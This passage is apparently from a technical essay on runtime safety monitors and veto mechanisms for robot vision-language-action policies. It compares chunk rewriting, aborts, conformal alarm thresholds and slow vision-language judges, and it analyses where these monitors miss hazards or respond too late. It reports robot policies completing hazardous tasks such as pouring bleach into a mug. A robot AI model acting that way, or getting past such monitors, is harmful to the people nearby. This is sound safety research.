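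The judge could instead send only a veto. PACS already switches to its verified stop whenever a check fails, so the software could treat the veto as a failed check. The software would have to keep the veto active across new chunks, which would otherwise continue the pour. But braking along the path is the wrong response here, because ending the pour requires a movement that the chunk doesn't contain. The bottle tips a little further as the arm slows, then stays tilted while the bleach keeps running into the mug.

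## Rewriting the rest of a chunk while the robot moves

Stopping the bleach pour requires generating new actions while the arm is still moving. Real-time chunking (RTC) does this on a schedule, whereas the system Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *CheckVLA* does it when an alarm goes off. They built the system on π0.5 and tested it only in simulation, on household tasks for a robot with an arm and a mobile base.

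### Checking a chunk against the cameras

If the gripper has closed on a cup and the next actions raise the arm, the cup should rise too. If the cup stays on the table, the policy can't respond until it next receives images. That wait can be long in CheckVLA's setting, where the robot runs 10 actions a second and a chunk of 50 actions lasts 5 seconds.

CheckVLA looks for such mismatches while the chunk runs. An image encoder turns each camera image into a set of numbers called features. A world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change, uses the latest features and the planned actions to forecast the features for the next eight steps. When a new image arrives, CheckVLA compares its features with the forecast, then makes a new forecast from them. One check usually takes 12 ms, well within the 100 ms that each action lasts.

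The forecast depends on the actions because the same image can show success or failure. A cup leaving the gripper, for example, is a failure unless the gripper was supposed to open.

A single mismatch is weak evidence, since contact, occlusion and sensor noise all cause mismatches. A second network therefore takes the mismatches from the last 32 steps and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on 3,600 simulated runs. Half were normal, a quarter were the policy's own failures, and the rest included a disturbance to the robot or an object, such as a knock. Disturbances that didn't stop the robot from finishing the task counted as normal.

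### From the slip to the new motion

In the paper's schematic example, the object slips in the gripper at step 15 of a 50-step chunk. Mismatches accumulate, and the risk score crosses the alarm threshold at step 20, half a second later. The policy then starts computing a new chunk, which typically takes 286 ms. Meanwhile, the arm executes steps 20 to 22 as planned, then switches to the new actions at step 23, 0.8 seconds after the slip. Without the monitor, the policy would not observe the scene again until step 50, 3.5 seconds after the slip.

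The new chunk has 50 actions, counted from the alarm. Actions 0 to 2 are the frozen prefix. Actions 3 to 29 overlap with the unexecuted part of the old chunk, and the software pulls them towards the old values. Actions 30 to 49 extend past the end of the old chunk, so there are no old values to pull them towards. If the network finishes early, the software waits until step 23 to start the new chunk. If the network takes 338 ms, as slow calls do, the software drops one more action and starts at step 24.

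### A larger alarm loosens the pull

In the mask that Black and colleagues designed for RTC, the pull towards the old chunk depends only on an action's position and the timing settings. CheckVLA also takes into account how far the risk score has exceeded the threshold. With the settings that Liu and colleagues chose, the weight of the old action is

W = exp(−1.38 e) × exp(−λ (h − 3)), for h from 3 to 29

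Here h is the action's index in the new chunk, and e is how far the risk score exceeds the threshold, in standard deviations of the score in normal runs. The decay rate λ is 0.9 for the arm and gripper and 0.6 for the base. At each refinement step, the software mixes the policy's proposed velocity with one that leads straight to the old action, and W is the second velocity's share of the mix.

The table shows both formulas applied to the arm in the schematic. The small alarm has e = 0.18 and the large one e = 1.74, the medians of the smallest and largest quarters of alarms in the paper's tests. RTC's weights use the same overlap of 30 actions and the same delay of three steps.

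| Step | Time after the switch | RTC | CheckVLA, small alarm | CheckVLA, large alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 s | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 0.1 s | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.2 s | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 28 | 0.5 s | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 33 | 1.0 s | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two kinds of weight aren't strictly comparable, because RTC's scales a correction while CheckVLA's sets a share of a mix. But CheckVLA drops the old plan much sooner than RTC, even after a small alarm. For routine changes from one chunk to the next, CheckVLA sets e to zero and uses a much slower decay, which keeps the motion smooth.

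To test the idea, Liu and colleagues restarted the simulator from 1,080 alarms and tried several constant weights. A weight of 0.75 worked best for the smallest quarter of alarms and a weight of 0 for the largest quarter, where it reached 49.1% success compared with 31.8% for a weight of 1. Over all alarms, the adaptive formula did slightly better than the best constant weight, with success rates of 47.6% and 46.0%.

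### What the threshold guarantees

Liu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on how past scores rank against one another. First they measured the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the risk score at each time step t in successful runs. They then let the monitor watch 400 other successful runs without intervening, and recorded the highest value of (r_t − μ_t) / σ_t in each run, where r_t is the risk score. The 381st smallest of those 400 peaks is q, and the threshold is

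δ_t = μ_t + q σ_t

A new run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that its peak lands above q is therefore at most 20 in 401, just under 5%. Formally,

Pr(r_t > δ_t at some step t | normal, successful run) ≤ 0.05

If a run would have succeeded without help, there is at most a 5% chance that the monitor will ever interrupt it. This bound holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so any one threshold may do slightly better or worse.

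The guarantee applies only to successful runs, so it does not cover missed hazards. A monitor whose risk score is always zero would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover interventions after the first, because the calibration runs contained no rewrites and a run with a rewrite no longer resembles them. It requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so a new kitchen, camera or control rate can invalidate it. In simulation, the monitor needlessly interrupted 4.8% of 1,800 new normal runs. The rate rose to 6.1% when the camera shook slightly and to 7.4% when something briefly blocked part of the view.

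Other robot monitors, including the failure detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), have the same one-sided guarantee. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a monitor that often raises false alarms is impractical, and nobody can guarantee detection without data on failures or assumptions about unfamiliar situations.

### Why a safety veto needs the opposite guarantee

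If the monitor interrupts the arm needlessly, the robot may fumble a task. If it misses a hand, someone may get hurt. A safety veto therefore needs a limit on misses, which Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, define as

Pr(warning | unsafe situation) ≥ 1 − ε

The same ranking argument works, but the scores have to come from dangerous situations instead of successful runs. With 19 recorded hazards and ε = 5%, the engineer sets the threshold at the lowest hazard score. A twentieth hazard is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold and going unnoticed.

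Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) obtained such examples in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* by having a person watch a robot's runs and stop any that became unsafe. The warning triggers in states close to those where the person stopped a run, so it comes earlier if the person stops runs earlier. This matters once a robot has started a chunk, because an alarm that leaves no time to brake is as bad as no alarm.

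Long runs make the limit harder to meet because each step is another chance to miss something. To account for this, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on software agents, divides the permitted miss rate by the number of steps. CheckVLA's runs average 390 steps, so a 5% limit per run would allow a miss rate of about 0.013% per step, and calibrating a threshold for that would take about 7,800 recorded hazards. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, but then the recorded runs as a whole must resemble the ones the robot will face.

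Limiting the miss rate does not limit false alarms. Luo and colleagues point out that a monitor that always warns meets their definition. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports high false-alarm rates in tests on language models whenever the permitted miss rate was low. The guarantee is useful only if the monitor's score is clearly higher for hazards than for normal work.

CheckVLA's risk score would probably fail that test because it measures surprise. Bleach running into a mug looks just as the world model predicts, so the score stays low. To catch the pour, an engineer would have to set the threshold so low that the alarm would go off during ordinary work. A hand reaching across the table is unexpected, but the score may miss it too if the hand touches nothing, because Liu and colleagues trained the risk network to ignore disturbances that don't affect the task. That training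 cut needless interventions under harmless changes from 14.8% to 6.5%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, make the related criticism that a robot can miss its grasp even when the monitor correctly predicts what the cameras will show. They trained a network to estimate, before the robot moves, whether the policy could still finish the task after running a given part of the chunk. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, π0.5's success rate rose from 56.8% with whole 50-action chunks to 94.65% when the network's estimates were used to choose how many of the 50 actions to run. The only consequence this score measures is task failure, so the bleach pour would pass because it goes exactly as the policy planned.

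### Results in simulated kitchens

RoboCasa365 is a set of 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. Over 50 test tasks, CheckVLA succeeded in 36.1% of runs, compared with 27.6% for a version that replanned every 39 steps. The two made nearly the same number of policy calls per run (10.2 and 10.1). Calling the policy on an alarm instead of on a schedule accounts for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point difference. The adaptive weight added 2.6, and a memory of earlier images, which is unrelated to rewriting, added 2.0.

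These gains don't fit the paper's count of rewrites. Without the memory, alarm-triggered rewriting raised success from 23.1% to 34.1%, or 165 more successes in 1,500 test runs. Yet the paper lists a rewrite in only 4.8% of those runs, or 72. That is too few to explain either the added successes or the more than two extra policy calls per run. The 4.8% may refer only to runs that would have succeeded anyway, since it equals the false-alarm rate, but the paper doesn't restrict it to them. This discrepancy makes the 8.5-point gain less certain.

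The detection tests are more informative about vetoes. Liu and colleagues disturbed 1,080 runs by knocking or moving objects, knocking the robot's base, or shifting its joints. They counted a detection as timely if the alarm came after the disturbance and the new actions could start while at least one of their repair methods still worked. They calibrated each monitor separately to a 5% false-alarm target.

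| Monitor | Needless first alarms | Timely detection | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 4.8% | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Forecast from images only | 5.3% | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| Forecast trained on shuffled actions | 5.1% | 37.9% | 31.0% |
| Classifier on the policy's features, once per chunk | 5.1% | 68.6% | 43.7% |

Without any monitor, the robot succeeded in 28.6% of the disturbed runs. The two weakened forecasts show that matching each forecast to the actual planned actions accounts for much of the benefit. The monitor in the last row did surprisingly well, given that it runs only when a new chunk begins, up to 5 seconds after the disturbance. Many of these disturbances must still have been repairable after several seconds, but a hand in the arm's path leaves far less time.

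CheckVLA raised an alarm in all 1,080 disturbed runs, but 22.1% of the alarms weren't timely. Only about 3% of all alarms came before the disturbance, so most of the untimely ones must have come too late.

### When a rewrite comes too late

Liu and colleagues also varied how long the policy takes to compute the new chunk. This table shows success rates after a disturbance, and all the methods in it start from the same alarms.

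| Response to the alarm | No delay | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA's rewrite | 55.8% | 53.2% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 31.4% |
| RTC's rewrite | 53.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 39.7% | 29.1% |
| Ignore it and wait for the next chunk | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |

When the delay exceeds roughly 0.9 seconds, rewriting does worse than ignoring the alarm. By then the new actions are based on images taken before the robot continued the faulty motion for another second, while the next regular chunk starts from fresh images. The comparison slightly favors ignoring the alarm, because the same delay would presumably also affect the next regular chunk.

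Even at the normal delay of 0.3 seconds, a single rewrite saved only 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and it caused 2.8% of those that would have succeeded to fail. Allowing repeated rewrites helped further, and 16.8% of disturbed runs had at least two rewrites. In 186 failures that occurred without artificial disturbance, CheckVLA gave a timely alarm in 70.4% and saved 21.6%.

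Annotators assigned a main cause to each of 140 of the remaining failures after disturbances. In 31.4%, the alarm was missing or came too late to leave any useful actions to rewrite. In 23.6%, recovery became physically impossible before the new actions could start, for example because an object had fallen out of reach. Occlusion or contact confused the world model in 18.6%. In 14.3%, the alarm was correct but the policy made a semantic mistake or generated poor actions. In the other 12.1%, a rewrite undid earlier progress, set off repeated alarms or interrupted a run that was going well.

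CheckVLA has no hardware results. The closest evidence from a real robot comes from *VLA-Corrector*, which drops the remaining actions after an alarm instead of letting them run during inference. With π0.5 on an AgileX arm, it raised average success from 55.6% to 73.3%. When someone moved the objects or targets during the run, success rose from 40.0% to 68.3%. So mismatch alarms work with real cameras. VLA-Corrector's threshold follows the median of recent mismatches and has no guarantees.

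### Triggering the rewrite from outside

CheckVLA's rewriting step needs a trigger time, the old chunk and the size of the alarm. Any monitor could supply the trigger time. A veto is a yes-or-no signal with no size, so the engineer would set the weight W to zero, as if the alarm were very large. In the tests, always rewriting with zero weight made 6.8% of the runs that would have succeeded fail, which is acceptable if vetoes are rare.

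Two CheckVLA features designed for task repair would have to change to handle vetoes. CheckVLA ignores new alarms while it computes a rewrite and for eight steps after the new actions start, 1.1 seconds in total. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers 55 cm in that time, so vetoes must be exempt from this waiting period. The arm also carries out 0.3 seconds of the old motion, or 15 cm, before the rewrite takes over. A safety filter such as PACS could brake the arm during those steps, with the braking motion as the frozen prefix, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

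The larger problem is that the same policy generates the replacement. It can replan after a slip because the new images show the object in the wrong place and it has learned from demonstrations how to pick things up. In the bleach case, the policy's inputs haven't changed, so removing the pull towards the old chunk shouldn't lead it to plan anything else.

After an alarm, *VLA-Corrector* steers its next chunk by computing how the scene should have changed, subtracting how it actually changed, and pushing the new actions to make up the difference. If the robot has drifted, this returns it to its intended motion. That is the wrong direction after a veto, when the intended motion is the one to avoid.

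Limits applied during generation are more promising. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) scales each refinement update so that the finished actions stay within hard limits, and does the same during training so that the policy learns to work within them. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* constrains the path that the whole chunk would produce. Either could in principle stop a rewritten chunk from pouring if the veto is expressed as a limit on the bottle's tilt. If the bottle is already tilted past that limit when the veto arrives, every possible chunk starts in violation, so the system also needs a rule for returning to the permitted range.

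A rewritten chunk also needs checking again. CheckVLA's monitor would compare the images with a forecast based on the new actions, so it would not raise an alarm if the robot poured a second time as planned. Only the semantic judge could reject the second pour. Each judgment takes 1.5 seconds, so unless the arm waited for the result, the new actions would run for more than a second before the judgment was ready.

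## Dropping the rest of a chunk and looking again

Discarding the remaining actions is simpler than rewriting them mid-motion, because the arm can wait while the policy computes a new chunk from new images. Two systems from 2026 do this. A pressure sensor triggers the discard in CLAP, and a small neural network triggers it in SV-VLA.

### A lost seal ends the chunk

In *CLAP*, Zou, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to stack 8 cm blocks with a suction cup on a Unitree Z1 arm. The policy predicts 50 actions at a time and the arm runs the first 25 at 30 Hz, so it moves open-loop for 0.83 s. If the cup drops the block early on, an arm running an ordinary policy finishes the motion with the cup empty.

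CLAP adds a pressure module, which costs a few dollars, to a side branch of the vacuum line. When the cup seals against a block, air stops flowing and the line reaches the pump's vacuum limit. If the cup leaks, the pressure stays between that limit and atmospheric pressure. The software counts the cup as holding something only when the cup is sealed.

At each step, the software checks whether it has commanded suction while the cup holds nothing. If this happens on four steps in a row, it ends the chunk, takes new images and asks the policy for a new chunk:

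k* = min { k ≤ 25 : d_k = 4 }

Here d_k is the number of consecutive failed steps up to step k, and k* is the step at which the chunk ends. If the count never reaches four, the arm runs all 25 actions. Zou and colleagues chose four because a seal forms within one or two steps if it forms at all.

Four steps last 0.13 s. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 7 cm in that time, compared with 42 cm over a full run of 25 actions. If the seal is equally likely to break at any of the 25 steps, the wait for new images averages 0.43 s without the rule and 0.13 s with it. Both waits exclude the time the network needs to compute the new chunk.

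### Why vacuum and not a camera

The cup covers the part of the block it holds, and the block hides the cup, so the cameras cannot see the seal when it matters. A better camera in the same place could not see it either. A force sensor in the wrist could detect the missing weight of a dropped block, but the gripper already has a vacuum line, which measures the seal directly.

The reading also changes the policy's inputs. In the π0.5 baseline, the gripper input is the last suction command. After a missed grasp it is still "suck", which normally means the robot is holding a block. CLAP uses the measured state instead, so when the software discards a chunk, the new inputs include the reason for the discard.

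Zou and colleagues also recorded 192 short demonstrations, 8.3% of the training frames, that cover suction changes and the positions a failed grasp leaves behind, so the policy has been trained on the situation it faces after an abort. A veto from a semantic judge has neither advantage. CLAP suggests fixing this by adding the veto to the policy's inputs and training on examples of how to respond to it, but that requires retraining the policy.

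### How much the abort adds

The tests used three tasks: placing one block on a pad, stacking two, and building two stacks of two side by side. Each version of the system had 20 trials per task.

| Version | One block | Two blocks | Four blocks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96.67% |
| No abort, pressure still an input | 100% | 90% | 85% | 91.67% |
| No abort, no pressure reading | 95% | 85% | 75% | 85.00% |

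The policy succeeded in 58 of 60 trials with the abort and 55 of 60 without it. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.44, so chance could easily explain the difference. Zou and colleagues call the result "an ordering rather than a measurement". They also retrained the policy for each version, which adds variation unrelated to the abort. On the two-block task, average stacking misalignment was also lower with the abort, at 8.4 mm compared with 10.8 mm without it.

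Giving the policy the pressure reading without the abort added four successes, about as many as the abort did. A policy that has the reading can retry when it next looks on its regular schedule, so stopping early saves only part of a second.

During long retries, the rule may keep cutting chunks short. If the suction command stays on while the arm repositions, the count repeatedly reaches four, and the robot runs only four actions per chunk until the cup seals. In one recorded grasp, the cup leaked for 4.9 s before it sealed. In some of the tests on execution horizons, running very few actions per chunk caused π0.5 to stall. Corrections can also do damage, since the arm sometimes moved into a block it had already placed.

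CLAP's trigger would not fire in the kitchen, because a hand in the arm's path leaves the seal intact. Discarding the rest of the chunk would work with any trigger, and a veto that is already reliable wouldn't need the four-step count.

### A small network that checks a long chunk

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification*, built SV-VLA around a version of OpenVLA that outputs 64 actions at a time. When this large policy plans a chunk, it also produces a summary of the scene and the instruction. A much smaller network, the verifier, combines that summary with the newest camera image and predicts a reference action for the current step. The software then measures how far the planned action a is from the reference action a′:

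E = norm(‖a′ − a‖₁)

E is the sum of the absolute differences between the planned action and the verifier's action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If E is at most 0.2, the robot executes the planned action. If E is larger, the software discards that action and the rest of the chunk, and the large policy plans again. Wang and colleagues trained the verifier to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations and left the large policy unchanged.

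They tested SV-VLA on three groups of tasks from LIBERO.

| Task group | Chunk of 8, no verifier | Chunk of 64, no verifier | Chunk of 64 with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 96.8% | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| Object | 98.3% | 77.2% | 95.3% |
| Spatial | 93.0% | 68.0% | 83.0% |
| Average | 96.0% | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Computing time per episode | 15.9 s | 5.7 s | 8.8 s |

The verifier recovered 11.4 of the 16.5 points lost with the longer chunk. On the Spatial tasks, the robot ran 37 actions on average before replanning. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 cut this to 28 without improving success. Raising it to 0.4 reduced success to 77.4%.

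When Wang and colleagues let the verifier's own actions drive the robot, success on the Spatial tasks fell to 15.5%. The verifier is a very poor policy, but it is useful for deciding when to discard the remaining actions. It needs the current image to time discards well. When the verifier did not receive that image, the robot replanned after 13 actions on average and succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% when it never discarded any actions.

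As an alarm for hazards, the verifier has the same weakness as CheckVLA's risk score, and E would stay low during the bleach pour.

### Whether the simulator waits

On Wang and colleagues' graphics card, a call to the large policy takes 1.373 s and a call to the verifier takes 0.081 s. They do not state whether the simulation keeps running during these calls. Their published algorithm runs each step in sequence and reaches a new state only after the robot executes an action, so the simulation almost certainly pauses. The standard LIBERO tasks also have no objects that move on their own, so little would change even if the simulation kept running.

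The success rates therefore do not account for slow replanning. On a real arm with position control, the robot would stand still for about 1.4 s after each alarm. This is acceptable if the danger comes from the arm's own motion, but not if the arm must act, for example to turn an already tilted bottle upright. Under asynchronous execution, the arm would keep running old actions during the call. At 20 ms per action, 1.373 s is about 69 actions, more than the whole chunk.

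Checking every action would also be difficult at that rate, because one check takes as long as four actions. The reported call counts suggest that the verifier ran less often than the algorithm specifies. With chunks of eight, the policy made 14.5 calls per episode, which is about 116 actions, so checking at every step should take around 100 calls, but Wang and colleagues report 13.3. That would be about one check for every nine actions, or less often if the episodes ran longer, unless the paper counts calls differently.

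### Whether the old actions cause the failures

Discarding the rest of a chunk makes sense for task success if the outdated actions make the robot fail. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested this on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out five instructions in a row. Each test case has three runs with identical actions up to the start of one instruction. Nothing changes in the first run, a change is in place when the instruction begins in the second, and the same change arrives while the robot is moving in the third.

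The evaluation ran each of ten policies on 1,526 held-out cases. A change that arrived mid-motion lowered success on the affected instruction by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the policy. Perceptual changes, such as a shifted camera, image noise or different lighting, lowered success by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were there from the start. For physical changes, such as a moved block, a new obstacle or a push on the arm, timing had no detectable effect (−0.6 points, 95% interval −2.2 to +0.9).

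Changes that arrive mid-motion harm performance no more than changes present from the start, which suggests that outdated actions are not the main problem. However, a robot that is already near the block has less left to do, and this advantage could hide some harm from the queued actions. When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction, the advantage under perceptual changes disappeared for all ten policies.

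Another diagnostic run isolates the effect of the queue. It repeats the mid-motion run, but the software empties the queue at the moment of the change, so the policy immediately plans again from the changed view. The table gives results under perceptual changes for the six of the ten policies that execute more than one action per look.

| Policy | Actions per look | Effect of discarding the queue (points) | 95% interval |
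|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 10 | −1.5 | −2.8 to −0.3 |
| X-VLA | 20 | −4.7 | −7.1 to −2.4 |
| π0.5 | 5 | +0.5 | −2.2 to +3.0 |
| UniVLA | 12 | −2.1 | −5.2 to +1.0 |
| MoDE | 10 | −0.2 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 19 | −5.1 | −10.3 to +0.3 |

Discarding the queued actions clearly hurt two policies and did not clearly help any. This is plausible for perceptual changes, because the objects the robot needs have not moved, and the new actions are based on a noisy or shifted view instead of a clean one.

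Physical changes are closer to a hazard, but there is less evidence about them. In an exploratory test of three policies with 67 to 79 cases each, discarding the queued actions changed the success rate by +1.3 points for FLOWER, −3.0 for MoDE and +5.8 for X-VLA. All three intervals include zero, but X-VLA's extends to +16, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

The four policies that look again after every action, and so have no queue, lost 7.4 points on average after a change, compared with 6.6 for the six that have a queue. These are different models, so the comparison is rough, but looking at every step didn't protect them. The arms' paths also suggest that old targets were rarely the problem. After a block moved, the gripper usually turned towards the block's new position within a few steps, and it passed through the old position in only 27 of the 150 failed runs.

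Pakdamansavoji also tested a trigger on FLOWER that resembles SV-VLA's but uses the full policy instead of a small verifier. Every two steps, the policy computed a new chunk, which replaced the queue if its first five actions differed enough from the queued ones. Physical changes had lowered success by 8.5 points. The trigger recovered 1.5 of those points, and emptying the queue at exactly the right moment recovered 2.3, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero. After perceptual changes, the trigger lowered success by 1.8 points.

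None of these policies executes more than 20 actions before looking again. SV-VLA gained 11.4 points by discarding parts of 64-action chunks in scenes with no outside changes, so its gain probably comes from correcting errors that build up over a long open-loop run. The benefit of discarding for task success seems to depend on chunk length, and running π0.5 for 25 or 50 actions falls between the 20-action and 64-action tests.

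### Looking more often

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. In each pair, the second run repeats the first one's actions until the gripper nears its target, and then one thing in the scene changes. Every policy's success rate fell, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The rate for π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%.

On 800 of these pairs, Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four of the policies ran between looks, from two to 16. In all 18 combinations of policy and interval, success was still 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower with a change than without one. X-VLA did worse when it looked more often, succeeding after a change 10.8% of the time with two actions per look and 39.2% with 16. It also predicted shorter chunks at the shorter intervals, which may explain part of that drop. But π0.5 predicted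 ten actions at every interval, and it also did best at its longest tested interval, eight actions.

A camera test gives more direct evidence about the effect of old actions. In 84 cases, a policy succeeded both when the camera stayed in its original position and when it started in the shifted one, but failed when the camera moved partway through. In 13 of these, the robot executed no queued actions after the change, so something else must have caused the failure. In the other 71, it executed some, which may have contributed.

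Extra looks did not help, but cleaning up noisy images before they reached X-VLA raised its success rate after the noise began from 40.7% to 47.7%.

### What task success measures about a hazard

These results help estimate how much performance drops when a monitor wrongly empties the queue and the policy replans. Under perceptual changes, the drop is at most about 5 points, and for several policies it is close to zero. On 200 undisturbed chains of instructions, FLOWER completed 4.55 instructions on average both with and without the automatic trigger. A monitor that only discards chunks can therefore tolerate more false alarms than one that stops the arm until a person restarts it.

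Task success is a much weaker measure of whether the robot avoids harm. In LIBERO-MAX, an obstacle placed in the approach region lowered the policies' success rates by only 1.8 to 8.3 points. The arms may have steered around it or pushed it aside, since either counts as a success if the arm finishes the task. An arm that correctly stops for a hand and stays stopped counts as a failure.

A more relevant measure is how much of the old motion the robot still carries out. Zhang and colleagues recorded this for six policies, which executed an average of 2.0 to 7.5 queued actions after a change before processing a new image. At 1 cm per action, the kitchen arm would move 2 to 7.5 cm based on outdated images, plus whatever distance it covers while the network computes. Emptying the queue removes the motion from queued actions, even if the success rate stays the same. The software must also reset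 the rest of its stored state, as it must after a halt under real-time chunking.

The gap between task success and safety is clearest in a small CALVIN-MAX test that changes the instruction instead of the scene, which resembles passing a veto to the policy as a new command. The ten policies' success rate on the new task was 9.4 percentage points lower when the instruction changed mid-motion than when they had it from the start. They still succeeded in 192 of 230 runs, which is encouraging for vetoes given as instructions, provided the policy has learned the new task. In nine of the 230 runs, however, the robot completed the original task after the instruction had changed. The benchmark counts five of those nine runs as successes because the robot then completed the new task as well. If the original task had been pouring bleach into a mug, the robot would have poured it even in those five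 runs.

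## A slow vision-language judge that can cancel motion

A policy that has learned only from safe tasks completes dangerous ones almost as often, so vetoing the bleach pour requires a semantic judge. *HazardArena* fine-tuned π0 on safe demonstrations and ran it on a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction. Each hazardous task had safe counterparts with similar movements. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones, which included mixing cleaning products and handing a dangerous object to a baby (a soft mannequin). A judge could refuse such tasks, but most judges need more than a second to answer, and many chunks last only a second.

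### One stored answer for many actions

The wrapper in *HazardArena* runs the slow judge outside the control loop. It queries the judge once at the start of a task and again about every 20 control steps, while the robot keeps moving. Each query contains the instruction, one camera image and a short label for the kind of interaction, such as "pour" or "insert". The judge returns a risk score between 0 and 1, a decision to allow or refuse, and a brief reason.

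The software stores the latest decision and checks it at a gate just before the commit point, which for a pour is where the vessel enters the space above the target container. The researchers describe the wrapper's hold command as zero motion, but their policies output absolute gripper positions, so a row of zeros would send the gripper towards the robot's base. To hold still, the wrapper has to repeat the arm's current position instead.

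The query does not include the planned actions, so the answer concerns only the task and the scene, and it remains valid across chunks as long as neither changes. The bleach is in the bottle from the start, so the first refusal may well arrive before the bottle reaches the mug. If a hand appears halfway through, however, the scene has changed and earlier answers may no longer be valid.

The default judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, takes 3.04 s per query. A query is due every 20 control steps, which is 0.4 s at 50 Hz and 2 s even at 10 Hz, so each new query is due before the previous answer arrives. If the software lets queries overlap at 50 Hz, the stored answer is always 3.0 to 3.4 s old. If it waits for one answer before sending the next query, the stored answer can be 6.1 s old. Overlapping queries can also return out of order, so the software should keep the answer based on the newest image, not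 the one that arrived last.

### How often the judge is right

The researchers scored the judge on a fixed set of scenes, half of them hazardous. It refused 83% of the hazards and 14% of the safe tasks. The rates differ widely by type of hazard:

| Type of hazard | Hazards refused | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
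| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge missed about a quarter of chemical hazards and about a quarter of food hazards, and some cases, such as bleach in a mug, could count as either. It also allowed the robot to throw away valuables, giving that action a risk score of only 0.10.

Most of the information came from the text. Without the image, the judge refused 92% of hazards but also 25% of safe tasks. With only the image, it refused 24% of hazards. A smaller judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did about as well with both inputs, refusing 87% of hazards and 15% of safe tasks. It answered in 1.66 s, and the larger model took 1.4 s longer with no benefit in this test. All these scores come from single scenes, so they measure how often the judge answers correctly, not whether a refusal reaches a moving arm in time.

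### When the answer arrives after the chunk

Suppose the robot runs one-second chunks back to back and the judge takes two seconds to respond. Chunk A starts at 0 s, when the software sends the judge the current image and the planned motion. Chunk B starts at 1 s and chunk C at 2 s, when the judge's refusal of A arrives. By then A has been over for a second, and the judge has not received C. The arm has carried out 100 actions since the image was taken, which is 1 m of motion at 0.5 m/s.

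If the software waits until now to send its next query, the judge will assess C, and B will go unchecked. Sending a query with every chunk would cover B too, but it requires running two queries at once, and each answer still arrives a second after its chunk has ended. Shortening the chunks to 25 actions doesn't help either, because the refusal still arrives after 100 actions, which now make up four chunks instead of two.

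Measured answer times vary by a factor of about 30. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) timed general-purpose models on 240 questions about what a robot should do next and whether its last motion had worked. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) timed monitors that look for danger in household video, including the paper's own system, HD-Guard. The table covers these models and monitors along with the judges in *HazardArena*, and assumes each action lasts 20 ms. The last column gives the share of time the arm would move if it waited for a verdict before every one-second chunk and each chunk took 90 ms to compute.

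| Model or system | Time per answer | Actions finished meanwhile | One-second chunks finished meanwhile | Time in motion if every chunk waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.28 s | 13 | 0 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.17 s | 58 | 1 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.66 s | 83 | 1 | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.04 s | 152 | 3 | 24% |
| HD-Guard | 3.10 s | 155 | 3 | 24% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.25 s | 312 | 6 | 14% |
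| GPT-6 Astra | 8.72 s | 436 | 8 | 10% |

The researchers used different questions and computers, so small differences between their timings mean little. The 1.5 s assumed for the judge when comparing stop routes is towards the fast end of those timings.

Only Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answers while the chunk it is judging is still running, but it was right on just 55% of 80 yes-or-no questions about whether a motion had brought the robot closer to its current goal. GPT-6 Astra was right on 76%. A judge has to interpret motion in a similar way, although these questions were not about safety.

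Frame rate is a poor guide to this delay. The small model inside HD-Guard can take in up to 10 frames a second, but took an average of 3.07 s to answer when run alone.

### Stopping whatever is running

The simplest rule is to act on every refusal, whichever chunk is running when it arrives. HD-Guard works this way. Its small model labels each video frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once. A yellow label sends recent frames to a larger model while the robot continues, and the robot stops if the larger model finds a hazard. The small model keeps monitoring during this check and can still trigger a stop itself.

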